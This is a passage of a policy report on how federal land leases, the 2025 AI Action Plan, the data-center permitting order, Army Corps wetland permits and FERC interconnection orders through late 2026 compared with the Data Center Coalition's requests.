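Developers in Idaho would also have to pay for the whole project and eventually dismantle it. *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that the Department of Energy would not share its internal power network, water rights or a fiber connection. DCC got more of what it wanted on environmental review, because officials said they would apply categorical exclusions liberally to the Idaho projects they selected.

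The department missed its target of starting construction in 2025. It did not ask for offers at Paducah until November, and slides published by the National Academies list the deadline as January 30, 2026.

### What had been leased or built by December 2026

Progress at the four chosen sites was slow. The department had expected to announce its Idaho selections in December 2025 but does not appear to have done so. Pounds reported in August 2026, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department had rejected the proposals it received for Oak Ridge for the time being. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and Portsmouth.

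The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, manages the Savannah River project. In July 2026, it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power (NNSA, 2026). NNSA stressed that the selection was not a final lease award.

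Nine days later, the Department of Energy announced the companies it had picked for Paducah in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Brookfield would develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. Kentucky regulators still had to approve the power contract, and the department expected construction to finish in 2031.

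The largest project was at Portsmouth, which was on the original list of 16 sites but not among the four chosen in 2025. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, for a 10-gigawatt campus. SB Energy agreed to pay for new transmission lines and faster cleanup of the site.

Some of SB Energy's other commitments went further than DCC's proposals. It agreed to a special rate for data centers, while DCC had wanted the same terms for all large customers. It also promised to use less electricity or supply backup power to the grid during emergencies.

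Officials broke ground at Portsmouth on March 20. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) describes a first phase on 189 acres of the federal site. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported that SB Energy had since applied for permits to fill streams and wetlands on just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, so it was unclear whether the first buildings would be on federal land.

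OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of the campus for 20 years. It expected the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly from the existing grid, and the rest through 2032 as new plants and lines opened. That schedule is close to the one implied by DCC's build times, and even the first stage would miss the department's 2027 target.

On November 18, 2026, Pike County (2026), which contains the Portsmouth site, published proposed terms for public comment. Each data center would be exempt from property taxes for 15 years, and SB Energy would instead pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned data centers. The county still listed construction as "expected to begin in 2026," and it had not yet reached a final agreement with the company.

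## July 2025 to December 2026: the Action Plan, the permitting order and what followed

The Action Plan of July 23, 2025, did not bind agencies, but the permitting order Trump signed the same day, Executive Order 14318, did, and it set several deadlines. This difference matters most for wetlands, where the plan went much further than the order.

### Recommendations in the Action Plan

The plan's infrastructure chapter recommended creating new categorical exclusions for data centers, making federal land available for data centers and their power plants, and expanding the use of FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects. It also recommended streamlining or reducing rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

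The administration recommended exploring whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit under Section 404. It said any such permit should cover sites as large as a modern AI data center and be one that "does not require a Pre-Construction Notification," a phrase quoted in the senators' letter to the Corps (Senator Schiff's office, 2025). DCC had asked for "robust" thresholds, and dropping the notice for every project is about the most permissive threshold possible.

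For electricity, the plan favored keeping existing power plants open, getting more out of existing power lines, and connecting "dispatchable" sources first. These are sources that can produce power on demand, such as gas and geothermal plants, but not wind and solar farms without storage. The plan also recommended more training for electricians and other workers who build and run data centers.

### Instructions in the permitting order

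The order's benefits go to "Qualifying Projects," and the definitions in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) are narrower than they first appear. A data center counts only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI work, such as training models or running them. It then qualifies in any of four ways:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
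- It adds more than 100 megawatts of load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Any data center that meets the definition therefore also passes the second test. A 60-megawatt data center does not meet the definition, even if its owner spends $700 million. The $500 million test matters more for supporting projects that use little power, such as a transmission line, a gas pipeline or a transformer factory. Smaller DCC members, and those that mainly rent space for ordinary cloud computing, could get little direct benefit from the order.

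The order gave agencies 10 days to identify existing NEPA categorical exclusions that could help qualifying projects. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that coordinates NEPA policy, then had to work with them on new exclusions. The order did not exempt any project by itself.

The permitting order changed how agencies treat federal money. If federal aid covers less than 50% of a project's cost, agencies must presume that it does not give them enough control to trigger NEPA. If a company built a $1 billion data center on private land with a $400 million federal loan, the agency would presume that the loan did not require an environmental study. With a $600 million loan, the presumption would not apply, and the agency would have to consider how much control it had. If the company built on federal land instead, the lease would trigger NEPA whatever the size of the loan.

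Under FAST-41, a federal council publishes a project's permitting schedule on a public dashboard and coordinates the agencies involved. The order allowed the council's director to list qualifying projects and told the director to speed eligible ones toward full "covered" status. Opponents of a covered project have two years to sue over its federal permits, instead of the usual six. This shorter deadline was the closest the order came to the faster court review Levi had wanted, but only Congress could shorten the deadline for other projects. The dashboard also lets opponents see what is coming and when.

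On wetlands, Trump gave the Army 180 days to review whether qualifying projects needed a new nationwide permit. The order did not require the Army to create one or mention acreage or notice. Wildlife agencies had to consult on the next ten years of common construction work as a whole, which could spare builders some separate consultations about endangered species.

The remaining instructions concerned land and money. The Departments of the Interior and Energy had to offer suitable sites, and the Defense Department was to lease land on military bases competitively. The Commerce Department had to start an initiative that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (commitments to buy what a project produces). The order provided no new funds for any of this.

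### How the documents compare with DCC's requests

In this table, "met" means that the plan or the order adopted a request, even if no agency had yet carried it out.

| DCC's request | What the plan or order contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A nationwide wetland permit with looser limits | Plan: explore one, without notice. Order: review the need for one | Partly met |
| Categorical exclusions from detailed NEPA study | Both: develop new exclusions | Met |
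| Shorter lawsuits over environmental studies | Order: more projects in FAST-41, which has a shorter deadline for suing | Partly met |
| Faster interconnection and better transmission planning | Plan: grid improvements, with priority for dispatchable power. Order: no new interconnection process | Partly met |
| More certainty for utilities that build for data centers | Order: possible loans, guarantees and offtake agreements | Partly met |
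| A strategic transformer reserve | Order: possible aid for transformer factories, but no reserve | Not met |
| Leases of 99 years on Department of Energy land | Order: land, but no lease length | Not met |
| More training for construction and operations workers | Plan: apprenticeships and other training | Met |

A match does not prove that DCC caused a provision, since Meta and many other commenters had made similar requests.

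In its statement on the plan, the Data Center Coalition said it was pleased that "many of our policy recommendations were incorporated," though it did not identify them. Levi praised the faster permitting and the workforce measures, especially pre-apprenticeships and hands-on training at universities. He also listed work that remained: a modern transmission system, faster interconnection and secure supplies of essential components, including semiconductors. The statement thanked Trump for the plan but did not mention the permitting order, which contained the binding instructions.

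### The disagreement over wind and solar

On August 4, DCC wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking the department to keep its existing rules on tax credits for wind and solar projects, Groom reported for Reuters. Trump had ordered the Treasury in July to tighten those rules, including the test for whether a project has started construction. Developers use that test to secure a credit before it expires.

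DCC argued that "any regulatory friction" slowing new generation would make it harder to meet demand from AI. The advisory firm Clean Energy Associates had projected that stricter rules could reduce planned US solar capacity by about 60 gigawatts through 2030. Solar farms produce roughly a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the loss would equal about 15 gigawatts of continuous power. That is still large compared with the average demand of 37 to 66 gigawatts implied by the Department of Energy's forecast for data centers in 2028.

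The permitting order's list of power equipment reflects the opposite preference, covering gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources but not wind or solar. Leaving those out is defensible, because data centers run at night and in calm weather. But DCC was concerned about speed, and a solar farm that opens in 2027 can be worth more to a developer than a reactor that opens in 2035, even if the reactor better matches a data center's needs.

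The Treasury issued its guidance on August 15. Under it, most projects could no longer qualify by spending 5% of their cost, but developers could still qualify by starting significant physical work, so DCC kept part of what it had asked for.

### Would a data center permit pass the "minimal effects" test?

Activities covered by a nationwide permit must be similar in nature and have minimal effects. The eight senators mainly argued that large data centers would fail the minimal-effects requirement, but their point that those effects could "vary wildly" between projects also raises doubts about whether the projects are similar in nature.

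The administration could answer that each project would involve a similar activity, filling wetland to make room for a building, which it already allows for stores and factories. This is a good argument for including data centers in an ordinary commercial permit, but a much weaker one for raising the acreage limit or dropping the notice requirement. Without a notice, the Corps might not learn that a marsh was unusually valuable until a builder had filled it.

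The senators also pointed out that a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. That is a serious local concern, but a data center that uses a lot of water might not disturb a wetland.

### What the Corps did

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers had published its draft of the next nationwide permits on June 18, 2025, five weeks before the order. It issued the final version on January 8, 2026, eleven days before the order's deadline for reviewing the need for a data center permit. The final version, *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), renewed 56 permits and added one for projects that help fish and other aquatic life get past barriers. The permits took effect on March 15, 2026.

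The Corps added data centers to the developments listed in Nationwide Permit 39 rather than creating a separate permit for them, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026). The Corps kept the half-acre limit and the pre-construction notification requirement, and declined to make the larger changes that some industry groups wanted. It also explicitly included pharmaceutical factories for the first time, according to E&E News' *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers*.

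Almost nothing changed for the two companies in the earlier example. The one filling 0.4 acre still has to notify the Corps, though it no longer has to argue that a data center is a kind of commercial development. The one filling 2 acres still needs an individual permit or a new site plan.

Environmental groups objected even to this. In *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) criticized the Corps for creating a "separate nationwide permit pathway" for data centers without assessing their distinct effects. The Corps' list of 57 permits contains no separate permit for data centers. NRDC's complaint about the missing assessment is stronger, but Corps officials can still add conditions after receiving a notice, or require an individual permit if they expect more than minimal harm.

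The Corps also reported that in fiscal year 2024 it took an average of 55 days to process a notice under a nationwide permit and 253 days to process a standard individual permit. The difference, about six and a half months, is much less than the couple of years that Taft told Rogin and Corkery a new permit could save. Both figures could be right, since large or contested sites may wait far longer than the average, but a typical project would probably save months.

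In spring 2026, the Corps asked for ideas on making the program more efficient and limiting "unnecessary review." In May, Willson reported that lobbyists for AI data centers, mining companies and other industries were urging the Corps to expand the permits further. That description is too broad to show whether DCC was among them.

### Fewer wetlands to protect

Many developers were already avoiding the longer process because of *Sackett v. EPA*, the 2023 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed federal protection for wetlands. In July 2026, Willson reported that dozens of data centers were skipping time-consuming permits as a result. Opponents were finding that one of their strongest ways to challenge a project had "all but disappeared."

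The ruling can help a project that still needs a federal permit. Suppose only 0.4 acre of the second company's 2 acres of wetland has a continuous surface connection to a protected stream. The other 1.6 acres no longer count toward the federal limit, so the company can use Nationwide Permit 39 and fill all 2 acres, unless state law protects them.

*Sackett* thus gave many developers much of what DCC wanted from a new permit. A higher limit would now mainly help projects that would fill more than half an acre of wetland that is still protected. These include some of the largest campuses, so the request still matters to DCC's biggest members.

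### Air permits

The order had also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to help speed up air permits. In December 2025, the agency opened a web page with guidance on permits and air quality modeling. On January 20, 2026, senior EPA officials met DCC to discuss clean air rules and grid reliability. Aaron Szabo, the agency's head of air policy, said afterward that it would announce permitting reform "in the near future," according to EPA (2026). Officials also said they had discussed communities' "valid concerns" about data centers. A federal change would mostly work by altering the rules that state regulators apply. It could save time if it removed duplicate paperwork, but would carry more risk if it let diesel generators or gas turbines run with less pollution review.

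### The federal interconnection case

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a standard process for connecting data centers to the grid, which neither July document had created. The proposal covered customers using more than 20 megawatts. FERC asked whether customers willing to cut their use when the grid was strained should get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large customers should pay for all the grid upgrades they required.

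DCC supported a standard process. It told FERC that a patchwork of rules was creating uncertainty and delaying investment, Utility Dive reported. But it attached conditions: existing agreements should continue on their own terms, advanced projects should not need new studies, and the rules should support stand-alone data centers that buy power from the wholesale market and other sources. Microsoft commented that studying new power plants and new customers together could reduce the cost of upgrades, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules to Power Up More 'Large Load'*.

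State regulators objected that FERC had never claimed authority over connecting retail customers, and that federal law left this to the states. Mark Christie, a Republican and former FERC chairman, called the proposal one of the biggest federal "power grabs" he had seen in 21 years as a regulator. The grid operator PJM warned of lawsuits, which could have added to the uncertainty that DCC wanted to end.

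Large customers disagreed about paying for upgrades. The Steel Manufacturers Association said data centers might be able to afford the full cost, but new electric steel mills almost certainly could not. *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a compromise that state commissions, utilities and technology firms proposed. Large customers would pay first and get some of the money back if the upgrades later benefited everyone.

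On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees, rather than adopting a national rule. Each operator had to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. The orders changed no rules by themselves, as Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. They also left out utilities in regions without such an operator, though FERC might act there later, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026).

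FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), cites a forecast that the region's peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, 30 of them from data centers. FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts instead of 20, and studies completed within 60 to 90 days. It claimed authority over how grid operators study large customers' effects on the transmission system, but left retail sales and the siting of data centers to the states. Commissioner David LaCerte explained that commenters had pleaded for regional solutions, and warned that FERC would impose its own if a grid operator's response was inadequate.

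DCC got some of what it wanted. FERC said it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, which was one of the coalition's conditions, though trade groups for utilities and power producers had asked for similar protection. FERC also pushed for clearer and faster studies. But a company building in several regions could still face several sets of rules.

The orders also left the argument about bills unsettled. FERC asked PJM to consider publishing the cost of upgrades for large customers and requiring agreements to recover it. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states replied that FERC had not dealt with how PJM divides those costs among customers. Commissioner Judy Chang wrote that a promised payment might not protect other customers if nobody had calculated the actual cost of serving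 the data center.

Under a separate plan, PJM could have cut power to data centers that did not bring enough new generation with them. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision spared data centers in the region a compulsory version of the flexibility that DCC had said should be voluntary, but it did not reduce the power shortfall.

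The grid operators' answers to the June orders were due on August 17, but FERC had offered to consider pauses of up to 90 days. Major operators filed their proposals on November 16. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review. Others focused on flexible demand, clearer costs, or rules for customers that bring their own generation. Patel (2026) counted five sets of reforms in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, all of which would need FERC's approval.
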